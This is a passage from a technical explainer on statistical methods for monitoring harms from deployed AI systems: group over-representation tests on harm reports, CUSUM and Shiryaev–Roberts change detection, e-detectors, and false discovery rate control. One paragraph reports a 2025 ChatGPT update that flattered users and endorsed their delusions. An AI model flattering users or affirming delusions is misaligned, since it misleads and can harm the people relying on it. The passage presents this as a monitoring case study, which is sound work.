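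A sequential test raises an alarm when the data look especially bad, so the estimated effect at that moment is usually too large. Even if the harm is real, the estimate will normally shrink somewhat as more data arrive.

### Testing which groups are over-represented

A national vaccine system has data on how many people received each injection and how often they became ill before. Someone who collects complaints about an AI system often has neither figure. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that requires only the makeup of the system's users. It looks for subgroups, such as women over 65, whose share of the reports is too large for their share of the users.

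Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of users. The null hypothesis is that its share of reports is at most $\beta s$, where $\beta$ is the degree of over-representation that the analyst will tolerate. Each group has its own e-process, which starts at $W_0 = 1$ and changes with every report:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t (x_t - \beta s)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. An algorithm uses earlier reports to set the size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1. With $K$ groups, the test flags a group when its $W_t$ reaches $K/\alpha$. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below $\alpha$.

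For example, take a group with 10% of users, a tolerance of $\beta = 1.5$ and a constant bet of 0.5. Each report from the group multiplies $W$ by 1.425, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.925. If exactly 15% of reports come from the group, the average factor is one. If 30% do, $W$ grows by about 5% per report. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a test of this group alone needs $W$ to reach 10, which takes about 45 reports. Correcting for 29 groups raises the threshold to 290, which takes about 110 reports. The threshold is 29 times higher, but the wait is only about 2.5 times longer because $W$ grows exponentially. In their own vaccine data, Dai and colleagues found that the correction caused a relatively minor delay.

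Over-representation among reports does not prove greater harm, because some groups complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability of reporting divided by the probability of being harmed. A group's over-representation is its relative risk multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio relative to the population's. It follows that if this relative ratio is at most $b$,

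$$\text{relative risk} \ge \frac{\beta}{b}$$

If a group is at least 1.75 times over-represented and no group over-reports by more than 25%, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the population average. The reports provide no estimate of $b$, so it has to come from other evidence or an assumption.

A second formula gives a minimum for the share of the group that has been harmed, if the analyst assumes how often its members file true and false reports. For example, if harmed members report at twice the population's average rate and unharmed members report at the average rate, an over-representation of 1.5 implies that at least half of the group has been harmed.

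Dai and colleagues first tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and processed the reports in the order the US vaccine reporting system received them. With $\beta = 2$, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With $\beta = 3$, the dates were 5 April and 15 May. Researchers later confirmed that both groups have a higher risk.

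This case was favourable because Dai and colleagues already knew which diagnosis to examine. Searching 1,000 diagnoses in the same 29 groups would raise the threshold from 290 to 290,000 and roughly double the number of reports needed. The researchers also estimated each group's share of vaccinated people by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

Dai and colleagues' other example uses US mortgage applications made to three large lenders in 2019. They count it as harm when an applicant is refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they divide applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them from the records of 183,000 refused applicants. They compared three reporting patterns, each with 100 random orderings.

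| Who reports | Highest relative report-to-incidence ratio | Reports before an alarm, $\beta = 1.2$ | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before an alarm, $\beta = 1.8$ | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

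The figures are averages, and the 16,425 excludes one ordering that produced no alarm within 40,000 reports. The test flagged groups with a clearly higher risk even when most reports did not reflect the harm in question. The formula did not guarantee this, because with a relative report-to-incidence ratio of up to 2.7, an over-representation of 1.2 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.44. The flagged groups had a high risk because of how refusals were distributed in these data, and the result could differ in another dataset.

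A simpler test that counts each group's reports and relies on a large-sample approximation was faster but less reliable. When $\beta = 1.6$ and most reports came from applicants with poor finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

Neither example involves real complaints about an AI system. Applying the test to a chatbot would require data on the age and sex of its users and of the people who complain. Like New York's disease scan, the test would also miss a harm that rose equally in every group.

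### When publicity changes who reports

The inequality only helps if the bound $b$ holds throughout the monitoring period. News coverage can break it within days.

Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and account for 10% of its harm reports. Then a news story about teenagers and chatbots makes them or their parents three times as likely to report a problem. Their share of reports rises to 25%, although the chatbot is no more dangerous to them than before. A test with $\beta = 1.75$ and 29 groups would flag them after roughly 320 further reports. The alarm would be statistically correct, because teenagers are over-represented among reports. But an analyst who still assumed $b = 1.25$ would wrongly conclude that their risk was at least 1.4 times the average. The true value of $b$ is 2.5, so the guaranteed minimum is only 0.7 times the average.

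Publicity can also hide a harm. If teenagers have twice the risk of other users, they file about 18% of complaints when everyone is equally likely to report a harm. If a story about AI and jobs then triples reporting by adults, the teenagers' share falls to 7%.

Copied reports can also invalidate the guarantee. It assumes that reports arrive independently, or at least that the next report's chance of coming from a given group never exceeds $\beta s$ when the null hypothesis is true. When one viral post prompts fifty similar complaints from the same group, that chance is far higher for a while, and the test counts each complaint as a separate piece of evidence.

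Publicity affects the content of reports too. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their delusions. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The problem affected nearly everyone and was easy to illustrate with funny or shocking examples. Some users deliberately provoked bad answers to post them. A fault that affects few people and makes a dull post would attract much less attention.

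Sequential tests can also run directly on social media posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and tested whether the frequency of posts on a topic had risen by more than 5%. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist began to increase after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. The earliest alarm would have come on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any such effect.

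That date is the best result from several start dates and topic definitions, all chosen in hindsight. The definition based on the forum's first 16 weeks produced no alarm. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alarm at about the same time, and a live system would have had no obvious reason to treat either alarm as more worrying. The study also stresses that posts reflect what users find worth posting about. Posts about login problems and other basic questions became rarer over the three years, which raises the share of every other topic even if its count stays the same.

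The people who run a reporting system can reduce these problems by checking a random sample of reports to see whether the share describing real harm has changed since a news story. They can also ask a random sample of users about their experiences instead of waiting for complaints. Publicity may still affect who answers, but they will know the response rate in each group.

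## Detecting a change at an unknown time

A monitoring system usually has to detect when a series that was normal for months or years begins to rise. Statisticians call this *sequential change detection*, and they call the unknown date of the rise the *change point*.

Suppose the bank's AI phone assistant now has twice as many users as it did at launch, so that at past rates they would file four fraud reports a week. After a normal year, a software update doubles the rate to eight. If a week has $x$ reports, the likelihood ratio of a rate of eight to a rate of four, and its logarithm, are

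$$L = 2^x e^{-4}, \qquad \ell = 0.693x - 4$$

In normal weeks $\ell$ averages −1.23, and after the update it averages +1.55. A sequential test adds up every $\ell$ since the launch, so after the normal year the total is about −64. At the new rate, the total takes about 43 weeks to reach 3.0, the logarithm of the alarm threshold of 20, and nearly all of that time is spent getting back to zero.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

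If the analyst knew that any change must have begun in week $k$, the evidence for it after week $n$ would be the product of the likelihood ratios from week $k$ to week $n$, $L_k \times \dots \times L_n$. Since $k$ is unknown, the analyst has to consider one such product for each possible starting week. Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart uses the largest of these products, and the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure uses their sum.

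Neither method has to store the old data. Each new week multiplies all the existing products by $L_n$ and adds one more candidate, a change that began this week, whose product is just $L_n$. The largest product $C_n$ and the sum $R_n$ are therefore

$$C_n = L_n \max(C_{n-1}, 1), \qquad R_n = L_n (R_{n-1} + 1)$$

with both starting at zero. Analysts usually run CUSUM on a log scale and replace negative values with zero:

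$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

This reset stops a long normal period from counting against an alarm. The table applies both methods to four weeks of reports.

| Week | Reports | $\ell$ | CUSUM, $W$ | Shiryaev–Roberts, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 | +2.24 | 2.24 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 8 | +1.55 | 3.78 | 74.4 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.85 | 4.64 | 176.8 |

By week 4, the products for changes that began in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 60, 103, 11 and 2. CUSUM uses the largest, 103, whose logarithm is 4.64, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds all four. CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, here week 2, because that week has the largest product.

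None of these counts is extreme, and a weekly test at the 1% level would raise an alarm only at ten or more reports. The Farrington algorithm and the three-standard-deviation rule, which Allévius and Höhle describe, also test only the latest count, so they would not combine the evidence from three moderately high weeks in a row, each too low to raise an alarm by itself.

### What the threshold guarantees

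If nothing has changed, each likelihood ratio has an expected value of one, and so does each product of these ratios. After $n$ weeks the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the sum of $n$ such products, so its expected value is $n$. At the time of an alarm, the expected value of the statistic also equals the expected number of weeks elapsed. If the alarm requires the statistic to reach 100, the expected time to a false alarm is therefore at least 100 weeks.

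The CUSUM statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so at the same threshold its average run length (ARL) is at least as long. On the log scale, a threshold of $h$ gives an ARL of at least $e^h$. A threshold of 4.61 therefore gives an ARL of at least 100 weeks, and both methods then raise an alarm in week 4.

The true ARL of CUSUM can be much longer than this minimum. An analyst with a good model of normal weeks can use simulation to find a lower threshold that gives the intended ARL and detects changes sooner.

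In the 200-series system, an ARL of 1,000 weeks for each series means about ten false alarms a year if each chart restarts after an alarm. Weekly tests at the 0.1% level would produce the same number. Limiting the share of reports that are false across all the series requires a further correction for multiple testing.

### Why a longer run length costs little delay

Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, note that no method with a given ARL has the shortest expected delay for every possible change date. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed instead comparing methods by their longest expected delay over all change dates and all possible data before the change, which is known as *Lorden's criterion*. CUSUM's expected delay is longest when its statistic is at zero at the time of the change.

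Lorden proved that, as the ARL grows, the best achievable worst-case delay approaches

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{I}$$

where $I$ is the average of $\ell$ per observation after the change. CUSUM achieves this. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any ARL, if the distributions before and after the change are known.

The formula contains a logarithm because the statistic multiplies together the evidence from successive weeks. After the change, the log of the statistic grows by $I$ a week on average, and it raises an alarm when it reaches $\ln(\text{ARL})$. Making the ARL ten times as long raises this threshold by only 2.3.

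For the fraud series, with a baseline of 100, a rise to 120 and Poisson counts, $I$ is 1.88. With an ARL of 1,000 weeks, CUSUM needs about 6.9/1.88 = 3.7 weeks to detect the rise, while the weekly test at the 0.1% level takes 7.8 weeks. Raising the ARL from 100 weeks to 1,000 adds about 1.2 weeks to CUSUM's delay and nearly five weeks to the weekly test's. The formula is approximate, but *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a stricter bound that still limits CUSUM's average delay to 5.8 weeks.

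Lorden's link between sequential tests and change detection also works for other kinds of test. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), the analyst starts a new sequential test with every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a false alarm probability of 1%, the ARL is at least 100 observations. CUSUM is this method with Wald's test.

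Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible data before a change, which seldom occur. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the delay over the histories that have not yet raised an alarm, while still assuming the worst change date. By that measure, Shiryaev–Roberts comes within a constant of the best possible delay, however long the ARL. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that weekly tests maximise the chance of an alarm on the first observation after the change. A weekly test is therefore reasonable for a harm that is likely to appear as one large jump.

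### Wrong guesses and gradual rises

Both recursions need a guess at the new rate. The table shows how much the log statistic gains in an average week when the guess is right or wrong, for a baseline of four reports.

| Rise the chart assumes | True rate 5 | True rate 6 | True rate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | +0.12 | +0.34 | +0.79 |
| 4 to 6 | +0.03 | +0.43 | +1.24 |
| 4 to 8 | −0.53 | +0.16 | +1.55 |

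Assuming too small a rise delays detection. If the rate doubles, a chart designed for a 25% rise gathers evidence half as fast as one designed for a doubling. Assuming too large a rise is worse, as it is for Wald's test. If the rate rises only to five, the score on a chart designed for a doubling tends to fall, so it keeps returning to zero and the chart raises an alarm only after a chance run of high counts.

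Gradual rises cause the same problem. If the rate climbs steadily from four to eight over a year, a chart set to detect a doubling starts to rise, on average, only when the rate passes 5.8, after about 23 weeks, while a chart set to detect a 25% increase starts to rise after about six weeks. A chart set to detect a small increase is therefore safer for harm that spreads with AI use.

Averaging charts that assume different rises avoids having to choose one. On the four weeks of data above, Shiryaev–Roberts statistics that assume rises of 25%, 50% and 100% reach 28, 95 and 177. Their average is 99.9, just below the threshold of 100, so there would be no alarm for at least another week. In general, if one of three equally weighted charts assumes the right rise, the average reaches the threshold by the time that chart reaches three times the threshold. For a doubling, this delays the alarm by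 about 0.7 weeks.

Another remedy is to test for whichever size of rise fits the data best, as MaxSPRT does. This *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) method has no simple recursion, so the computation grows as the record gets longer. Analysts often save time by considering only recent start dates, but how far back they should look depends on the size of the change, which they don't know.

Astronomers have the same problem with bursts of gamma rays, which vary in both length and brightness. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) describes an algorithm for count data that doesn't require a fixed list of possible sizes. According to *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023), the algorithm uses the data to set the length of the interval it tests. *Poisson-FOCuS* also compares CUSUM with counting events in a fixed window. For any such window, some CUSUM chart would detect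 every burst the window detects, and possibly others. A few CUSUM charts could therefore replace separate tests of the last week, month and quarter.

If a harm develops in stages, such as a trial among a few users followed by a general release, the analyst can give each stage its own likelihood. Xie and colleagues describe two extensions of CUSUM that do this when the length of each stage is unknown. Both can still be computed with simple recursions, but the analyst must specify what the data look like in every stage.

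### When the model of normal weeks is wrong

The ARL guarantee fails if the likelihood ratio averages more than one in normal weeks. For the overdispersed fraud series, which has a variance of 300, the Poisson likelihood ratio for a rise to 120 averages about 255 in normal weeks, because a few high counts produce very large ratios. By a standard approximation, a threshold that should keep false alarms at least 19 years apart would instead produce roughly one a year.

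A negative binomial likelihood with the right variance restores the guarantee, but it lengthens the detection delay for a rise to 120 from 3.7 weeks to about 11.5. That is still much shorter than the delay of around 50 weeks for a weekly test with the correct limit.

CUSUM also accumulates small errors in the baseline. If the baseline is frozen at 100, ordinary growth to 116 sets off even the negative binomial chart after about 19 weeks at the new level, compared with about 83 for the weekly test. The accumulation that helps CUSUM detect slow harm also makes it more sensitive to slow changes unrelated to AI, so a frozen baseline needs particular care.

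### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues developed a method that does not need a full probability model. An *e-detector* is a running measure of evidence $M$ that starts at zero, is never negative and, when nothing has changed, satisfies

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. An alarm threshold of 1,000 therefore gives an ARL of at least 1,000, by the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts. The ordinary CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics are e-detectors when their likelihoods are correct.

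The general method for building an e-detector starts a new e-process with every observation. In betting terms, a gambler receives one unit of money each week and bets it on a change from that week onwards. The Shiryaev–Roberts version (e-SR) adds up the current values of all the bets, and the CUSUM version (e-CUSUM) takes the largest of those values. At the same threshold, e-SR never raises an alarm later than e-CUSUM. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector.

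For data between 0 and 1 whose normal mean is at most $m$, each observation $x$ can multiply the value of a bet by

$$L = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{x}{m} - 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Whatever the distribution of $x$, the expected value of $L$ is at most one if the mean is at most $m$. The observations need not be independent, but the limit on the mean must hold given all the earlier data. A series in which one bad week makes the next one worse could break this condition even if its long-run average is normal.

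Shin and colleagues applied a version of this method to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game had a margin above 80 points and that the team's expected margin was at most −1 before the change. They wanted to detect a rise in the expected margin to above +1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, e-SR raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when the star player LeBron James returned to the team. e-CUSUM raised its alarm on 6 February 2016. This shows that the method can work on messy data, but we can't judge its typical delay from one change with a well-known explanation.

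Their simulations are more informative on that point. They used yes-or-no data whose success rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500 observations. The worst average delay was 91 observations for CUSUM with the correct new rate and 124 for the GLR method, which had to estimate that rate. The two e-detectors fell between them, although they used only the information that the new rate was between 51% and 99%. The e-SR procedure used its universal threshold of 500, whereas the researchers tuned the other methods' thresholds by simulation.

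Lorden's formula would give a delay of 309 observations here, more than three times CUSUM's actual delay. The formula estimates the delay poorly for small changes when the threshold comes from simulation.

However, weak assumptions can delay detection. The formula for $L$ also works for weekly counts, which have no upper limit, because it requires only that they not be negative. The table compares it with CUSUM charts that assume more, using the fraud series. All three use a threshold of 1,000, and the true rate rises from 100 to 120. The first row is for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, and the other two are for the overdispersed series.

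| Assumption about normal weeks | Average weekly gain after the rise | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson counts | 1.88 | 3.7 weeks |
| Negative binomial counts with a variance of 300 | 0.60 | 11.5 weeks |
| Mean of at most 100, any variance | 0.17 | 41 weeks |

The third chart has to allow for series far more erratic than this one. It would suit a new type of AI incident report with no past data for estimating the variance. For fraud or hospital records with many years of data, a carefully checked model is better.

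### How early a false alarm can come

An ARL is only an average, so it doesn't show how often false alarms come early. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule with an ARL of four that raises a false alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh.

E-detectors rule out this behaviour. Ramdas proves that with a threshold of $b$, the probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations is at most $t/b$. With weekly observations, a threshold of 1,000 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm in one series during the first year to 5.2%. A similar bound applies when the length of the monitoring period depends on the data, with the expected length in place of $t$.

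Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies this bound for every data-dependent monitoring period can be written as an e-detector with a threshold. Rules that control only the ARL correspond to a larger class, which Ramdas calls *weak e-detectors*. A weak e-detector has to satisfy the inequality only when it crosses its own threshold, and the average of two weak e-detectors may not be valid.

Some rules outside the stricter class are useful. In an example from Ramdas with normally distributed measurements and an ARL of 100, one rule has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and about 0.9% at each later one. If the mean has risen by one standard deviation from the start, this rule has a 39% chance of detecting the change at the first observation, compared with at most 9.2% for any rule based on an e-detector with the same ARL. Its worst average delay is slightly longer, at 11.5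 observations instead of 10.8. A company might accept the longer delay in the first days after a product launch, when a fault is most likely to show.

Ramdas also shows that the limit on false alarms can depend on exposure, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot, instead of time. The analyst could set a threshold that allows at most one expected false alarm per ten billion conversations. The number of false alarms allowed per year would then rise in proportion to use. The analyst has to know each period's exposure before seeing that period's outcomes.

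### Dividing a finished record into periods

The algorithm that found a break in the deepfake incidents worked on a finished record, as much change-point software does. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) is one such method. As *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) explains, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{periods}} \text{cost of the period} + \beta \times \text{number of breaks}$$

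The cost measures how badly a single level fits the data in a period. The penalty $\beta$ sets how much another break must improve the fit to be included.

PELT works through the record from the beginning. For each time $t$, it finds the lowest total $F(t)$ for the data so far by considering every possible date $s$ for the last break:

$$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\left[F(s) + \text{cost}(s+1,\dots,t) + \beta\right]$$

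Trying every $s$ would be slow for long records. Suppose that splitting any period reduces its cost by at least $K$, which can be zero. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that PELT can permanently discard a date $s$ once $F(s) + \text{cost}(s+1,\dots,t) + K$ is at least $F(t)$, because a break at $t$ will then always do at least as well. PELT still finds the exact minimum. According to *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the record under certain conditions, mainly that the number of breaks grows as the record gets longer.

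PELT's penalty applies to one analysis of one record and does not set the average time to a false alarm (the ARL). An analyst who reruns PELT every week and treats a new break near the end as an alarm risks a false alarm each time. An extra week of data can also move or remove breaks that PELT reported earlier. The only way to learn the false alarm rate of this routine is to simulate all of its weekly runs on data without a change.

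PELT also uses data from after a break to locate it. This is a disadvantage for raising alarms but useful after an alarm, when investigators can compare the estimated date of the break with product releases and changes in reporting rules. They should first try several penalties, because the estimated date can change with the penalty, as it did for deepfakes.

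## Controlling false discoveries across many outcomes

When each of 200 series has its own chart, false alarms add up across the charts. Multiple-testing methods set one alarm rule for all the series. The evidence required for an alarm on any one series then depends on how many series the system monitors and, in some methods, on how many others also look unusual.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on ten p-values

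Suppose an analyst tests ten series in one week and accepts an error rate of 10%. The table shows the six smallest p-values. The other four are 0.21, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.88.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

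Separate tests at the 10% level would flag all six. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 1% and flags two. Each unchanged series then has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, so the chance of at least one false alarm among the ten, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), is at most 10%. This holds whether or not the series move together.

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR). It compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $k$ times the Bonferroni limit, finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flags every series up to that rank. Here $k$ is 5, because the fifth smallest p-value, 0.047, is below its limit of 0.05. BH also flags the fourth series, although its p-value is above the limit for its own rank. With a cut-off of 0.05, ten unchanged series would produce 0.5 false reports on average, which is 10% of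 the five reports.

*A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) notes that the FDR for independent tests equals the target multiplied by the share of series that have not changed. If nothing has changed, every report is false, so an FDR of 10% means a 10% chance of reporting any change.

This makes BH a poor fit for a system that applies it separately each week. With 200 independent series, it would make false reports in about five weeks of a year when nothing changed. If ten series rose during the year, each in a different week, and BH detected each one immediately, it would also flag seven or eight unchanged series. Over 40% of the year's reports would then be false, even though the FDR met the 10% target every week. This can happen because the weekly FDR counts the many weeks without reports as having a false share of zero.

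### An error budget for tests that never end

*Online* FDR methods control the share of all reports so far that are false, in a stream of tests with no fixed end. The oldest is *alpha-investing*, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes it in terms of an error budget, or "alpha-wealth". Each test uses up some of the budget, and each discovery restores some of it.

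Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced two methods called LOND and LORD. LOND sets the significance level for test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)$$

where $\alpha$ is the FDR target and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of discoveries so far. The $\gamma_t$ are shares of the budget that the analyst fixes in advance and that add up to at most one.

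Because the stream never ends, the shares must eventually become tiny. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ and a target of 10%, the first test has a level of 5% and the tenth about 0.09%. The 200-series system runs 10,400 tests a year. If it makes no discoveries all year, the last test has a level of about one in a billion. With Poisson counts, 167 fraud reports in a week would then be needed to trigger an alarm, compared with 133 at the 0.1% level.

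LORD bases its levels on when discoveries happened. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), which uses LORD to limit false findings by automated research systems, gives one version as

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{\tau_j < t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

where $W_0$ is the starting wealth and the $\tau_j$ are the times of past discoveries. With $\alpha$ at 10%, $W_0$ at 5% and the same shares as before, a late discovery raises the level of the next test to 2.5%. One week and 200 tests later, the level is down to about one in a million. The order of the tests within a week therefore matters a great deal. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) observes that these methods can benefit from a good ordering, which here would mean testing the most plausible harms first.

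If discoveries are scarce, the budget runs out, which statisticians call *alpha-death*. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) simulated a stream in which 1% of the hypotheses were real effects. Once the standard algorithm's budget reached zero, it made no discoveries for the rest of the run. A modified version stopped testing when its budget fell below 5% of the starting amount, waited until its past discoveries had lost most of their weight, and then started again with a fresh budget. This version gives a weaker guarantee, because old errors gradually stop counting.

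A fixed horizon also helps. If the system will run for five years, it can divide the budget equally among 52,000 tests. The level for each test is then about two in a million until the first discovery, and twice that afterward. The fraud series would need 150 reports at any point in the five years.

Several recent methods use e-values instead of p-values and report a hypothesis when its e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. The simplest is e-LOND, which Xu and Ramdas introduced in 2024. It uses LOND's levels and works under any dependence between the tests. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, developed e-LORD, which can adjust its spending to past results as long as

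$$\sum_{j \le t} \frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1} \le \alpha$$

Under this rule, a discovery adds nothing to the budget, but later tests use less of it. After nine discoveries, a test at a given level uses a tenth as much of the budget as it would at the start. Zhang and colleagues dropped the reward for discoveries because dependent tests can go wrong together. If one unchanged series raises a false alarm, a strongly correlated one is likely to raise one too, and a reward for the first would add to the budget for testing the second.

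Two methods from 2026 waste less of the budget. *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) returns part of the budget a test used when the e-value exceeds its threshold. At a level of 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000, and an e-value of 1,001 is enough to return the full amount. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-LOND's thresholds are stricter than they need to be. With a 10% target and the shares used above, if the first e-value just reaches its threshold of 20, the second needs to reach 30 under e-LOND but only 10 under the paper's "closed" version. The closed version may need on the order of $t^2$ calculations for decision $t$, or about 100 million by the end of the first year, so the paper also offers a faster version. Both versions, like e-LOND, limit the expected value of the *highest* false share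 the list ever reaches, so the limit holds even if an analyst picks the worst moment to publish.

These improvements do little for a system that rarely finds anything. SCORE gives e-LOND and e-LORD a refund only after a discovery, so quiet years use up the budget as before. Online methods also treat each test as a new hypothesis to be decided once. That suits a regulator who assesses each new product once, but a system that checks 200 series every week would lose the accumulated evidence that makes CUSUM faster than separate weekly tests.

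### When many series move together

A recession can raise fraud, job losses and hospital visits in the same month. These are real changes, so no correction for multiple testing will remove them. Smaller shared movements caused by weather, holidays or the economy are part of ordinary variation. They don't count as changes in the series, but they make the series correlated, which affects the guarantees that these corrections provide.

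BH keeps its guarantee under *positive regression dependence*, which roughly means that a high value in one unchanged series never makes high values elsewhere less likely. For normally distributed data and one-sided tests for rises, this condition holds if no unchanged series is negatively correlated with any other series (Lei, 2026, *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*). A varied set of social outcomes could easily fail this condition because, for example, a weak economy tends to increase unemployment claims but reduce traffic and therefore road deaths.

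*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves that BH can exceed its target FDR when correlated tests look for both rises and falls. Statisticians had believed for about twenty years that BH was safe for such tests under any correlation. GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the series are unchanged, and one common factor pushes the unchanged series in the opposite direction from the changed ones. With a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) calculates that the FDR approaches 1.16% as the number of series grows.

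That excess is small, but Lei showed that the worst case can be any multiple of the target if the target is low enough. In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei (2026) proved an upper limit on the FDR that holds for any number of normally distributed series with any correlations. To guarantee an FDR of at most 10% using that limit, an analyst who looks for rises has to run BH at about 0.4%.

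An older correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli is much less strict than Wei's limit for a system of this size. It divides the target by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ for $m$ series and is valid under any dependence, normal or not. For 200 series the divisor is 5.9, so BH runs at 1.7%. Wei's limit would be the better choice only with about 200 billion series. The older correction is still strict, and on the ten p-values above it flags only the smallest, one fewer than Bonferroni.

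#### An average that hides bursts

A larger problem is that correlation can put the false share of any one list far from its average. Sun simulated 10,000 tests in which 10% of the series had changed, with a BH target of 10%. The false share averaged close to 9% throughout, but its standard deviation rose from about 1 percentage point with independent series to 5 points with a typical correlation of 0.1 and 7 points with 0.14. With only 200 series, the standard deviation would be roughly 8 points even without correlation, because the lists are so short.

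Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, use "bursty" for the extreme form of this behaviour, in which BH usually makes no false discoveries but occasionally makes a great many. They ran 25,000 simulations of 22,283 tests with correlations taken from gene data. The FDR was below its 10% target, but the false share was far higher in some runs. When tests were correlated only within blocks of 100, the false share stayed near its average, even with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block. This problem comes from strong correlations across the whole set of tests, and it is worst when few series have really changed.

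A monitoring system would usually be in that position. Suppose all 200 series are unchanged and share one common factor, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.25. In most weeks, BH with a 10% target flags nothing. In a week when the factor is 2.5 standard deviations above normal, a level it exceeds about once in three years, BH flags around 26 series. At three standard deviations, which it exceeds about once in 14 years, BH flags around 74. Staff would see no reports for years and then many apparent harms at once. All of these reports would be false, yet the FDR would be within its target because so many weeks have no reports.

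Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the common factors and removing them before testing. This should reduce the bursts of false discoveries, but if AI caused a harm that raised many outcomes at once, it would hide that harm too, because the harm would look like a common factor. Adjusting for a measured cause, such as the unemployment rate, is safer unless AI also affects that cause.

#### Why e-values tolerate correlation

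The *e-BH* procedure applies the idea of BH to e-values. With $K$ series and a target of $\alpha$, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank $r$ at which

$$e_{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

It then flags the top $r$ series. With 200 series and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a series flagged alone needs an e-value of at least 2,000, but ten series can be flagged together if each has an e-value of at least 200.

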